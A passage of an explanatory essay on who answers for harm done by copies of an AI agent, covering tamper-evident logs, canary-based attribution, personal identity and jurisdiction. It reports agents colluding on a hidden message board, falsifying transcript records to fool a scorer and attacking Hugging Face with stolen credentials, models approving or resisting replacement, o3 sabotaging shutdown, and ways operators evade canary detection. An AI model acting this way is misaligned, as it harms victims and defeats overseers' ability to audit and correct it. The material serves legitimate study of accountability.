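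The wholesaler has a harder task than the supplier, because it wants to prove that none of its copies broke in. Its log may show no break-in only because nobody recorded one. The wholesaler can check the log against a record that somebody else keeps. If the log lists 4,000 requests to the model in an hour and the cloud company's bill lists 4,037, then 37 requests are unaccounted for. The wholesaler could also send all its copies' internet traffic through a single gateway and keep the log there, where the copies cannot alter it.

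### How chained hashes reveal later changes

An operator that hears about a claim might edit its log before anyone asks to see it. Chained hashes make this detectable. The logging program calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hash of entry 501 = H(hash of entry 500, text of entry 501)

H is the hash function. Suppose entry 500 records the login to the supplier's system, and the contractor changes it to a harmless price search. The hash of entry 500 changes and no longer fits the hash of entry 501. Deleting the entry breaks the chain in the same way.

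A contractor that controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every hash from entry 500 onwards. The remedy is to send the latest hash to an outsider, such as an insurer, every hour. The insurer cannot read the log from the hash, but it can later check whether the log still produces the same hash. The contractor could then make undetected changes only to entries added since the last hash was sent.

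When a copy of the agent is forked, both forks inherit the same last hash, so the log splits into two chains with a common beginning. An operator that secretly keeps two versions of its log, one for the insurer and one for the court, produces the same pattern. An honest operator should therefore record the fork, with the identifiers of both copies, before either copy acts.

None of this shows that an entry was true when the program wrote it. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the European Commission discussion site Futurium, says that most agent logs are faithful accounts from the operator's point of view. Outsiders need a log they can trust without having to trust the operator.

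### The EU AI Act's record-keeping duties

The European Union's AI Act will require logs only for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and AI built into certain regulated products. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale.

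The company that provides the system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out. The same minimum applies to operators under Article 26(6), according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, the company's draft compliance guide.

Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, so nobody has to comply with them yet. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

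An agent that buys paper is probably not high-risk, so the supplier could not count on these rules even after 2027. The act also gives no specific guidance on which data to record, according to aai-institute's *Record keeping*. Article 12 does not mention copies or their parents, so an operator could arguably comply by keeping one undivided log for sixty copies. Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough if a victim discovers a break-in late or spends months finding out whom to ask.

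### Joining the victim's log to the model company's log

Even a good log is useful only to someone who knows whose log to request. The supplier knows what happened in its system but not who did it. The company that hosts the model (the vendor) has the rest of the evidence. It knows which account sent each request and what text the model received, but not which of its customers' agents caused harm.

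Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to join the two halves. They call the distinctive signal that they use a canary. The procedure has five steps:

1. An authorised investigator places the signal in something the agent is about to read, such as a web page or a reply in a chat.
2. The investigator notes when the agent read it.
3. The investigator sends the signal and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
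4. The vendor searches the text that its models received during that window and ranks the sessions that match. A session is one continuing exchange between an agent and a model, so it roughly corresponds to one copy.
5. The vendor warns or suspends the account behind the session, or identifies it to the investigator for legal action.

Unlike a registry of identifiers, a search by the vendor does not require anyone to register an agent in advance. It also keeps the investigator from seeing other customers' sessions.

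The simplest signal is a random string of characters, but any text will do if it is long enough and only one session received it during the window. The supplier cannot plant a signal for a copy that has been deleted, but text the copy already received could serve instead. If the supplier's web server had put a random reference number on every page it sent, and had saved those numbers, an investigator could ask the vendor to search for the one the intruder received. The search would work as long as the vendor still had the text.

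An operator that wants to avoid detection can have another program rewrite everything before the model reads it. In an early round of tests on conversations, vendors would have found nearly all random strings in unaltered text, but only about a fifth after rewriting. Chocron and colleagues therefore developed signals that depend on meaning or style instead of exact words. For example, an investigator might make a web page resemble a charity's site, or sound angry on the telephone.

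Many innocent sessions also contain angry callers, so a single feature like this is weak evidence. The investigator instead picks several features at random from a long list and keeps the choice secret. The vendor then looks for sessions that contain most of them. If the investigator plants k features and the vendor requires m for a match, the operator has to remove at least k − m + 1 to avoid one (three if k = 7 and m = 5).

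The operator may know the whole list, but it does not know which seven features the investigator picked. By the paper's formula, an operator that removes a fixed quarter of a 28-feature list has a 22 per cent chance of escaping, and one that removes half has an 81 per cent chance. To be certain, it would have to remove 24 of the 28. (These figures assume that it removes features perfectly and that the vendor recognises every one that is left.)

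### Detection rates and false matches

Chocron and colleagues tested their method on agents that hold conversations, read web pages or attack websites. In the test closest to the invented case, an agent built on a small, freely downloadable model attempted fifteen hacking exercises on purpose-built websites. The first row below comes from that test, and the other two from the earlier round.

| Test | Features required | Marked sessions found, text unaltered | Marked sessions found, text rewritten | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
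|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | 5 of 7 | 100% | 97%, or 84% if the rewriting program knew the list | 3.8% |
| Chats | 7 of 20 | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 3 of 5 | Nearly 100% | 82% | None in about 7,000 |

A later test used 180,000 marked and 180,000 unmarked conversations, all written by a model. When the investigator planted nine features, a program that knew the list tried to turn each one into a different feature. The vendor still found 92 per cent of the marked conversations when it required two matches, but only 47 per cent when it required four. A vendor that requires more matches accuses fewer innocent customers but misses more guilty ones.

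The hacking results are promising but come from a small test. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the detector's sensitivity after seeing how each setting performed. They also measured false matches only on original text, so rewritten text might produce more.

They argue that evasion is self-defeating, because a program that strips out signals also strips out information the agent needs. The evidence for this is good when the signals are strings. A program set up to find and remove them cut the agent's success rate at the exercises from 51 to 9 per cent. Even then, 77 per cent of the strings in file names got through, since the agent needed the names to find the files. When the signals are features of meaning, it is unclear how much evasion harms the agent's performance, because its success rate ranged from 21 to 50 per cent even without any rewriting. At one setting, the agent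 did better with the program that had the list than with no such program.

A false-match rate of 3.8 per cent would also produce about 380 chance matches if 10,000 unmarked sessions were active in the time window. Even if the vendor could limit its search to the hundred copies in the invented case, about four innocent ones would match along with the intruder. Chocron and colleagues describe the result as a ranked list for people to review, and a court should treat it as no more than that. A match with a long random string is much stronger evidence, because an innocent session is very unlikely to contain it.

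Search time grows in proportion to the number of sessions in the window, not the size of the vendor's whole archive. Searching the numbered word fragments that models read was about twice as fast as searching ordinary text. The speed tests covered at most 13,000 sessions, but a large vendor might have millions at once.

### Agents that run on their operators' own machines

The method works only when a vendor has logs to search. If an operator runs the model on its own machines, no outside company has such logs, and Chocron and colleagues exclude these agents from their work. They argue that even skilled attackers often accept dependence on a vendor to get the best models. One of their examples is a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets. Their argument weakens as freely downloadable models improve, because an attacker needs only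 a model that is good enough for the job.

The search leads to an account, which a criminal may have stolen or opened under a false name. Some vendors have offered business customers contracts under which the vendor does not store prompts, which would leave nothing to search. An agent that chooses its own targets may never visit the page where the investigator planted the signal, and Chocron and colleagues have not fully tested this situation. Copies can also pass text to each other. If the intruding copy sent the supplier's price list to the other ninety-nine, the signal would appear in a hundred sessions, and only the time it reached each one would suggest which copy had taken the list.

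Suppose the contractor ran its ten copies on its own hardware while the wholesaler and the Brazilian partner used a vendor. A search of the vendor's logs for the supplier's reference number would find nothing, but that could still help identify whom to sue. If other evidence showed that the intruder was one of the hundred copies, and the vendor's logs were complete for the other ninety, only the contractor would be left. If the vendor was abroad, the supplier might need a foreign court's help to have the logs searched.

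### The records of the Hugging Face attack

Nobody had to search for the account in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator. The case shows how much investigators can learn about individual copies when they have most of the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

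OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible to solve as intended. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack, mainly hoping to learn how OpenAI scored the exercises. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers ran on one unreleased research model, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

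The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The agents had chosen their own names for the board, and at first the investigators could not tell whether each name always referred to the same agent. They learned that "PHASEONE" was part of an agent's name, and not a stage of a project as they had thought, only on their third visit, when OpenAI had given them a much fuller set of transcripts. By then they could trace almost any message to its author. After trying to trace 100 random messages, they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

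One exchange shows how work could pass between copies. An agent called PHASEONE10841 started the main message board. About ten hours later, another agent introduced itself as an "exact duplicate" with the same task and much more of its computing budget left. It appears in the report as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. The older agent decided the newcomer could take over its research and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. PHASEONE[big] described the older agent as its predecessor and skipped a check that, according to the notes, somebody had already done.

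PHASEONE[big] then gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. OpenAI had started this agent separately from PHASEONE10841 rather than forking it, and only the notes connected the two. A lineage record would therefore not have shown the handover, which appeared only in the messages.

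### AI models as investigators

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for three people to read in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. This cost about 400,000 dollars in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. A victim in the Australian supplier's position could hardly spend that much to recover 100,000 euros, though its case would involve far fewer records.

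*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how well models do this kind of work. It uses records of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. Human experts marked the step responsible for each failure, meaning the earliest mistake without which the task would have succeeded, and the agent that made it. Lawyers use a similar test for causation. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for finding the exact step was right 14.2 per cent.

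Models have improved greatly since then, so those figures probably understate what they can do now. But the agents in that study often had different jobs, such as browsing or writing code, which makes it easier to tell which agent did what. A hundred copies with the same job would give a model fewer clues.

The Hugging Face investigation used a much newer model, and its AI assistants still made errors, though it was not a scored test. According to Wijk and colleagues, one assistant missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third failed to make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious and deceptive. The investigators think a human with enough time would have avoided most such errors. They did not notice any specific lies, but they could not rule out deliberate deception because the assistants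 ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

These results suggest using models to find passages that people then check. A court would have good reason to distrust a model's unsupported opinion that copy 7 was at fault, but it could read a log entry the model had found and judge it for itself.

### False and missing records

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained falsified records of what an agent had done. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments like this one. The agents wanted to be able to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. The true number may be higher, because the AI search for falsified records missed some, including one by PHASEONE10841.

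Chained hashes reveal changes to an entry after the program has written it, so they would not have exposed these entries, which were false from the start. An independent record of the same event is better protection. If an agent's transcript shows a harmless command but the server at the other end recorded an intrusion, investigators at least know that something is wrong. The agents' written reasoning was also useful, because they seldom tried to falsify it and it often included their plans to falsify other records.

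Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because an agent's computing environment sometimes reset. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its record, but not its messages on the board. An agent could therefore have posted something that it no longer remembered and that was missing from its transcript.

The investigators also had to reconstruct the timing, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and stop times for each agent and no times for individual actions. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. An error of a few seconds hardly matters in a history of a five-day incident, but it could matter a great deal to a supplier trying to match one login to one of a hundred copies.

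Names on the board were not always reliable either. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name, which set off an action. Some agents then began to sign their messages. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. But any agent could publish a key under any name, and one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

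### What belonged to one agent and what to the group

The records connect several important steps in the attack to particular agents. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 suggested asking whether anyone had login details for Hugging Face. The next day, 38148c found some that worked, probably on the orders of a third agent, MARB051. Early on 11 July, 38148c gained access to files on a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack. That afternoon, JAN183411 ran its own code there and became one of the main coordinators.

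The transcripts can also show which agents behaved better than the rest. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, although it kept using credentials it should not have had. These records could be a reason to treat the copies differently.

It is much harder to name one agent that caused the attack. The agent that found the login details was following up another agent's idea, and a different agent might have found them an hour later. PHASEONE[big] had organised much of the earlier effort to cheat, but it was not a main coordinator of the attack. Most of the attackers were not simply following orders either. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 25 were responding partly to an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 wanted information about the scoring. Wijk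 and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

Some results belong to the group in a stronger sense. The investigators think the agents together reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. Some agents even took risks that were likely to ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn from the outcome. Each agent's log would record what it contributed, but adding up the logs would not show how much of the harm each agent had caused.

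This uncertainty need not prevent Hugging Face from being compensated, since every agent was OpenAI's. If the 700 attackers had belonged to three separate companies, the records could have shown which company's agents found the login details and which first ran code on the servers. But a court could not have worked out from those records how to divide the loss among those companies and the operators of the hundreds of agents that joined later.

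## Whether copies are one agent or many

Even with a perfect record of what all hundred copies did, a court would still have to decide whether they were one agent or many. The answer seldom affects the supplier's claim for 100,000 euros, because a company would pay it, but it matters when somebody wants to punish or restrain the software itself. If each copy is a separate agent, only the contractor's copy that carried out the intrusion is guilty, but if all hundred are one agent, the other ninety-nine, including the wholesaler's sixty, share its guilt.

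Current law treats every copy as a thing, so courts do not have to decide whether copies are one agent or many. But O'Keefe suggests that courts may need doctrines for deciding when several instances of the same or similar models count as identical actors. Philosophers have long argued about a similar problem, in which a person divides in two.

### Three accounts of who is the same person

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke held that a person is the one who did a past act if they are conscious of that act as their own. He called "person" a forensic term, meaning one used to assign actions and the blame or credit for them. He applied it only to intelligent beings that can follow a law and feel happiness or misery. If AI agents feel nothing, no copy is a person in this sense and none can be blamed. The cases below assume that a copy can be blamed.

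Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined that surgeons put the two halves of one person's brain into two new bodies. Both patients wake up with the original's memories and character. They are two separate people, so they cannot both be the original. Nothing favours one over the other, so Parfit concluded that neither is the original. But he thought dividing in this way was about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters is psychological continuity, a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and traits that can lead to two people at once.

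Parfit discussed cases in which an operation divides one person into two in *Personal Identity* (1971). David Lewis replied in *Survival and Identity* (1976) that there were two persons all along, who shared one body until the operation, much as two roads can share a stretch before they separate.

People also disagree about what to count when counting AI agents. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not to the model or the hardware. Two forks of a conversation would then share a past but become separate entities as soon as they differ. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the rival view that identity lies in a persona, a stable set of character traits that the model can produce in many conversations. The paper compares the instances to the cycles of Chanda, an imagined character who never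 remembers earlier cycles but always has the same skills, temperament and values.

The persona view comes closer to making the hundred copies one agent, but it implies that one agent can hold contradictory beliefs at once. One copy may have read the supplier's warning to keep out while another believes it is welcome. The persona is therefore a poor unit for blame, which often depends on what the wrongdoer knew.

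### An act before the fork

Suppose one agent broke into the supplier's system on Monday, and the three companies started their hundred copies from its saved state on Tuesday. The blog Conscious Entities (2015) posed a similar puzzle about a robot called Crimbot 1. After Crimbot 1 does something bad, somebody loads its state into a new body, and the new robot promptly confesses. Punishing the robot that confesses seems natural, but somebody could load the same state into any number of bodies, and only one robot committed the act.

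Locke's test makes all hundred copies guilty, because each remembers the break-in as its own act. But if each copy were the same person as Monday's agent, the copies would all be the same person as each other, even though they now work for different companies and have separate memories. Locke also recognised that a being might remember doing what somebody else had done, and he trusted God's goodness to prevent anyone from being punished because of such an error. Nobody can rely on that with software, because an operator can paste a memory into an innocent copy or erase it from a guilty one.

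Locke held that people are responsible only for acts they can remember. He still thought courts were right to punish a man for what he did while drunk, even if he had forgotten it, because they could prove the act and he could not prove that he had forgotten. An operator could prove that a copy had forgotten an act by producing its memory file. A court that applied Locke's test strictly would then have to acquit any copy whose operator had erased its memory of the act, which would give operators a reason to erase such memories.

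Suppose an agent does wrong on Monday and is then forked into a hundred copies. On Parfit's account, no copy is identical to the original agent. If only the wrongdoer itself can deserve punishment, forking removes the guilt, which would make punishment far too easy to escape. If blame follows psychological continuity instead, all hundred copies inherit it. Parfit suggested that a convict deserves less punishment when his psychological ties to his earlier self have weakened. A copy that had spent a year on other work might therefore carry less blame than one just started.

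On Lewis's account, the program that broke in on Monday contained a hundred agents, one for each copy, and each is guilty of its own act. But if the contractor starts another copy in December, then there were a hundred and one culprits on Monday, so nobody can count the culprits until the last copy has started.

Pummer (2014), in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, shows that inherited blame also multiplies. He imagines a repentant murderer whose brain is split between two people, Lefty and Righty. If only Lefty had survived, he would deserve the full punishment. Righty's survival should not change what Lefty deserves, so Lefty still deserves the full punishment if both survive, and by the same reasoning so does Righty. The total punishment deserved therefore doubles simply because the murderer divided, and would rise a hundredfold with a hundred copies, which also seems wrong.

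Pummer says the puzzle also arises on Lewis's account. Anyone who wants to avoid the doubling must give up another plausible belief, possibly the belief that wrongdoers deserve punishment at all. *There's No Need to Rethink Desert*, a reply to Pummer, argues that nobody holds that belief in the form he gives it, and that stating it correctly removes the contradiction.

Compensation does not multiply in this way, because the supplier lost 100,000 euros only once. If Monday's agent broke in because of a flaw in its training or instructions, every copy has that flaw, and the operators have good reason to stop all hundred as a precaution, whether or not any of them deserves it.

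### An act by one copy after the fork

In the invented case, the copies had separated before one of them broke in, so only that copy is to blame under all three accounts. The other ninety-nine do not remember the break-in, none of them descends from the copy that did it, and Lewis's hundred agents had already separated by then.

This result is less secure for Parfit than it looks. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that his definitions make the relation that matters in survival hold between branches as well as within them. The relation would then run from the intruder back to the saved state and forward to a copy in Frankfurt. If blame could follow it, the Frankfurt copy would be responsible for a break-in it knew nothing about. A defender of Parfit can reply that blame should pass only forward in time, from the agent that acted to whatever continues it.

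*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively suggests that related instances of an AI "may have shared collective rights and responsibilities", for example over a reputation. It observes that the law holds people responsible for what they did much earlier in life, and that related instances could be more alike than a person is to their distant past self. This is a weak argument for shared blame, because a man of sixty developed from the twenty-year-old who committed the crime, whereas the Frankfurt copy did not develop from the intruder. A shared reputation is easier to justify, since one copy's behaviour is evidence of what similar copies may do.

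Shared memory is a harder case for Locke's test. If the copy that broke in writes "I logged in to the supplier's stock system" in a file that all ten Singapore copies use as their memory, each of them may later describe the break-in as its own. All ten would then be culprits under the test. Only a record kept outside the copies' memory could show that nine of them had merely read about it.

### A plan that several copies carry out

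Suppose three copies divide up the break-in. One finds a password, another logs in and a third downloads the prices. Working together does not make them one person under any of the three accounts. Each is responsible for its own part, and for the whole only if another rule makes it an accomplice. Human law has such rules for people who act together, like the two racing drivers, without treating them as one person.

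The timing of the plan matters more for copies than for people. If one agent devised the plan and then forked into three, each fork began with the full intention of carrying it out. On Lewis's account, all three were already present when the agent formed that intention, while on Parfit's, each inherited it. Either way, the whole plan is as much each fork's own as anyone's, which makes each fork more than a helper who was told to find a password. If the copies forked first and one of them recruited the others, the recruits may have known only their own tasks.

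Forks can also coordinate without making an agreement. O'Keefe expects that agents may soon predict almost perfectly what their own copies are thinking. Two forks in different countries could then each do half of a job because each correctly expects the other to do the rest. A court looking for a common plan would find no messages between them to prove it. The similarity between the copies would be the best evidence, but innocent copies that happened to make the same choice would look just as similar.

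### An act by a copy that is later merged or deleted

If somebody deletes the intruder and nothing continues it, no remaining copy is to blame under any of the three accounts. If the operator restores it from a backup, blame depends on when the backup was made. A copy restored from a backup made after the break-in continues the intruder and inherits its guilt, while one restored from an earlier backup is in the same position as the other ninety-nine, because it branched off before the act.

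Suppose instead that the intruder and an innocent copy merge their memories into a new copy, and both originals stop. By Locke's test, the new copy is guilty because it remembers breaking in. On Parfit's account, it continues both originals, but perhaps each only in part, so it might deserve less punishment. On Lewis's account, a guilty agent and an innocent one now share one program, so punishing the guilty one also punishes the innocent one. An operator could exploit this by merging every copy that misbehaves with several that have not.

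### Companies that split and merge

Company law has long dealt with divisions and mergers without settling which company is "really" the original. When one European company absorbs another, all the absorbed company's assets and liabilities pass to the buyer. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Modelo Continente* (2015) that these liabilities include a fine imposed after the merger for breaches of employment law committed before it, since companies could otherwise escape fines by merging.

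When a company splits, a plan assigns its debts to the successors. If the plan does not cover a debt, EU law makes the successors jointly and severally liable for it, although countries may limit each one's liability to the net assets it received. In *LivaNova* (2024), the court applied this rule to environmental damage that resulted from the company's actions before the split but came to light only afterwards. German law goes further by making all the companies in a split jointly liable for earlier debts, for five years in most cases.

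These rules work well for an act that took place before the fork. If Monday's agent had belonged to an algorithmic corporation that later split into three, the supplier could claim from the successors without asking which was the original. The total claim would stay at 100,000 euros. The rules also work well for a merged copy, because whoever took over the assets would also owe the debt.

The rules on company splits work because a company's assets are limited and a split divides them, so creditors can follow the money. Forking an AI agent duplicates its memory, skills and instructions in full but creates no money, so creditors gain nothing from a copy that owns nothing. The rules also don't cover acts after the fork, since a company that has split off is not liable for what its former sister company does later. And they transfer debts without transferring guilt. A successor pays because it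 holds the property, even if everyone who did wrong has left.

Successors can abuse the freedom to allocate debts. In October 2021, Johnson & Johnson used a Texas law on company divisions to move its liability for talc claims into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy days later. A federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2023 because the subsidiary was not in financial distress. Operators of agents could similarly try to assign liability for all past wrongs to one fork and all the money to another.

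### When a penalty on one copy deters another

When the aim is to deter future acts rather than assign blame for past ones, whether copies count as one agent depends on their goals. In Arbel and colleagues' story of the twins Anna and Betty, punishing Anna for what Betty does deters Betty only if the two share goals.

Identical copies do not necessarily share goals. Arbel and colleagues explain this with "indexical" goals, which count as fulfilled only if a particular agent fulfils them. Somebody who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. An AI agent might likewise want to be the one that helps its user, rather than just want the user to get help. Two forks with that goal are potential rivals, whereas two forks that just want the user to get help want the same thing. The rivalry is possible even with identical files because "I" refers to a different copy in each.

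Suppose copy 7 of the contractor's ten could save 2,000 euros on paper by breaking in, with a 50% chance that a court will respond by taking 10,000 euros from copy 8's budget. The expected loss is 5,000 euros.

- If copy 7's goal is that the contractor gets cheap paper, whichever copy buys it, the loss outweighs the gain. A penalty on copy 8 deters copy 7.
- If copy 7's goal is to make its own purchases cheaply, copy 8's loss does not count. Copy 7 breaks in unless the penalty falls on its own budget.

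Because the copies share a goal, a fine on one can deter the others. Deleting one is a weak threat, though, because the other nine can take over its work towards that goal. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that when a group's members would sacrifice themselves for a collective aim, sanctions might have to target the group's goals or whoever created its members. They add that such a group can survive the actions of any single country if its members are spread over several.

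This all assumes that someone can find out a copy's goals. Arbel and colleagues concede that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one. A court would usually know the copies' instructions, which are some evidence of their goals, but an instruction to "buy paper cheaply" does not show whether a copy's goal is to buy the paper itself or for any of the copies to buy it.

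### Whether models regard their copies as themselves

*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) includes a conversation in which a user points out to Claude that other instances of it are running at the same time. Claude describes itself and another instance as "two separate but equally valid expressions of Claudeness". A single conversation is weak evidence, because a different question could have drawn a different answer.

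In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) took five freely downloadable models and trained versions of each to identify "I" with one of five things: its weights, the running process, the model family, its goal or its preferences. The training used 1,200 short questions and answers for each identity, which stated what the model was but expressed no wishes or values. Hao and Ho then described situations and had each version choose between options, usually 64 times per situation. In one, another deployment had the same weights, memory, goal and preferences, and the model had to decide whether that deployment was itself. In others, it had to approve or reject a plan to replace or copy it. The figures below are averages over the five models.

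| What the training identified "I" with | Identical deployment "is me" | Approves replacement by an identical deployment | Approves replacement by an unrelated one | Approves making a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
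| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

The untrained models almost never regarded an identical copy as themselves. They also accepted replacement by a copy slightly less often than replacement by an unrelated system, so they showed no sign of the loyalty that copies with shared goals would have to each other. A small amount of training changed this greatly. The 39 per cent figure for the model family probably understates the change, because many of the negative answers described both copies as parts of one self.

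These results show that the threat of deletion as a penalty might influence one agent but have no effect on another with the same abilities. Versions that identified with their weights usually resisted the deletion of every copy of those weights, but they approved a shutdown in 74 per cent of decisions when an identical deployment would continue. Versions that identified with the running process approved only 11 per cent of the time. Since the difference came from training, a developer could create it on purpose or by accident. A developer that trained its agents to regard all copies as one self would bear some responsibility if penalties on single copies then failed to deter them.

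Hao and Ho measured choices in imagined situations, where the models had no tools and could not act on their choices. They also used a single training run for each version. Palisade's shutdown tests, by contrast, recorded what models did. Arbel and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 resisted less when told to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". The other models did not show this effect, so the influence of wording may vary by model.

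In the same tests, o3 sabotaged the shutdown in most of the first 100 runs but not all, which gives a rough idea of how much copies can differ. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also differed, since hundreds joined the attack while at least one refused. Neither case measures how far two forks' goals drift apart after a month of different instructions and memories. But the shutdown tests show that a shared model is not enough to predict what each copy will do, which is a good reason not to infer one copy's guilt from another's.

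### Whether people blame all AI systems for one

People may condemn all the copies even if philosophers and courts do not. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested this in *The AI Double Standard* with two online experiments, which had 720 and 684 US participants. Each participant read about a human or AI assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues got into trouble. In the other, it installed ordinary software and nothing bad happened. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do various immoral things.

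| Group that participants rated | After the ordinary act | After the immoral act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, one assistant's misconduct damaged the reputation of its whole group, with no statistically significant difference between chatbots and humans. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general or humans in general. The AI's misconduct still raised the rating for AIs in general by 1.10 points, about two-fifths of the rise for Ezal itself, while the human's misconduct made no significant difference to the rating for humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans. The double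 standard was in how much one act changed participants' opinion of the group, since they still expected worse behaviour from humans than from AIs after reading about the bad AI.

Participants judged how likely AIs were to act immorally, not whether other AIs were to blame for what Ezal had done or who should pay for it. The experiments also did not involve copies of one agent. People might generalise even more readily from one copy to another, since copies really are alike, or less readily if they learned that the copies had different operators and instructions.

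Even a direct measure of blame would only show what people think. Manoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which participants held a criminal's biological relatives morally responsible for the crime, although courts do not convict the relatives. But the German wholesaler might prove that none of its sixty copies broke in and still lose customers who had heard that "the agent" did.

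## Which country's courts and laws apply

Suppose the logs show that the contractor's seventh copy broke in, and everyone accepts that the contractor is responsible. The Australian supplier still has to find a court with power over a company in Singapore. It also needs to know which country's law that court will apply, how to get evidence from abroad, and whether it can collect any money if it wins. These questions have separate answers, so a German court may apply Australian law, and an Australian court may award damages that no court in Singapore will enforce.

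### Which courts may hear the claim

A claimant can nearly always sue a company in the country where the company is based. In the European Union, the Brussels I Regulation sets this rule and treats a company as based wherever it has its registered seat, central administration or main place of business. The claimant can be from any country. The supplier could therefore sue the wholesaler in Germany over what any of its sixty copies did, wherever that copy ran.

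For wrongs such as negligence, Article 7(2) of the regulation also lets a claimant sue in the courts of the place "where the harmful event occurred or may occur". In *Bier* (1976), a Dutch nursery complained that a French mine had discharged salt into the Rhine and damaged its plants. The EU's Court of Justice held that the nursery could sue either where the mine had acted or where the damage occurred. A French victim of one of the wholesaler's copies could likewise sue in either Germany or France. This does not help the Australian supplier, whose damage occurred outside the EU.

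The regulation mostly leaves it to each EU country's own law whether its courts can hear a claim against a defendant from outside the EU. German law lets a claimant sue a foreign company where the wrong occurred and sometimes where the company has assets, but it has no general rule for adding foreign co-defendants to a German case. A German court could probably hear the claim against the wholesaler but not the claims against the Brazilian partner and the contractor.

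Australian courts could hear claims against all three operators and the US developer. Their rules generally allow a claim against a foreign company over a wrong that caused damage in Australia. The company can object that Australia is a "clearly inappropriate forum", but that is hard to argue when the victim and its computers are there.

### How little a server's location decides

Courts have usually refused to treat a server's location as decisive. In *Football Dataco v. Sportradar* (2012), the German company Sportradar published live football statistics from servers in Germany and Austria, and British betting companies gave their customers access to the statistics. The companies that manage data for the English and Scottish leagues said Sportradar had copied their database. Sportradar replied that any infringement took place only where its servers were.

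The Court of Justice disagreed, pointing out that Sportradar's rule would let companies escape EU law by putting their servers outside the EU. It held that sending the data to a user in Britain was also an act in Britain if the evidence showed that Sportradar was targeting people there. That evidence could include its contracts with British betting companies and its choice to cover English matches. The court also held that a website does not target a country merely because people there can open it.

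In *Wintersteiger* (2012), a trade mark case about an online advertisement, the same court held that the advertiser had acted in the place where it was established, because the location of the server was too uncertain. Neither case involved a break-in, but the reasoning fits agents well. If the wholesaler set up a copy in Frankfurt and a cloud company ran the model in Sweden for a few seconds, the brief run in Sweden is by itself a poor reason for a Swedish court to hear the case.

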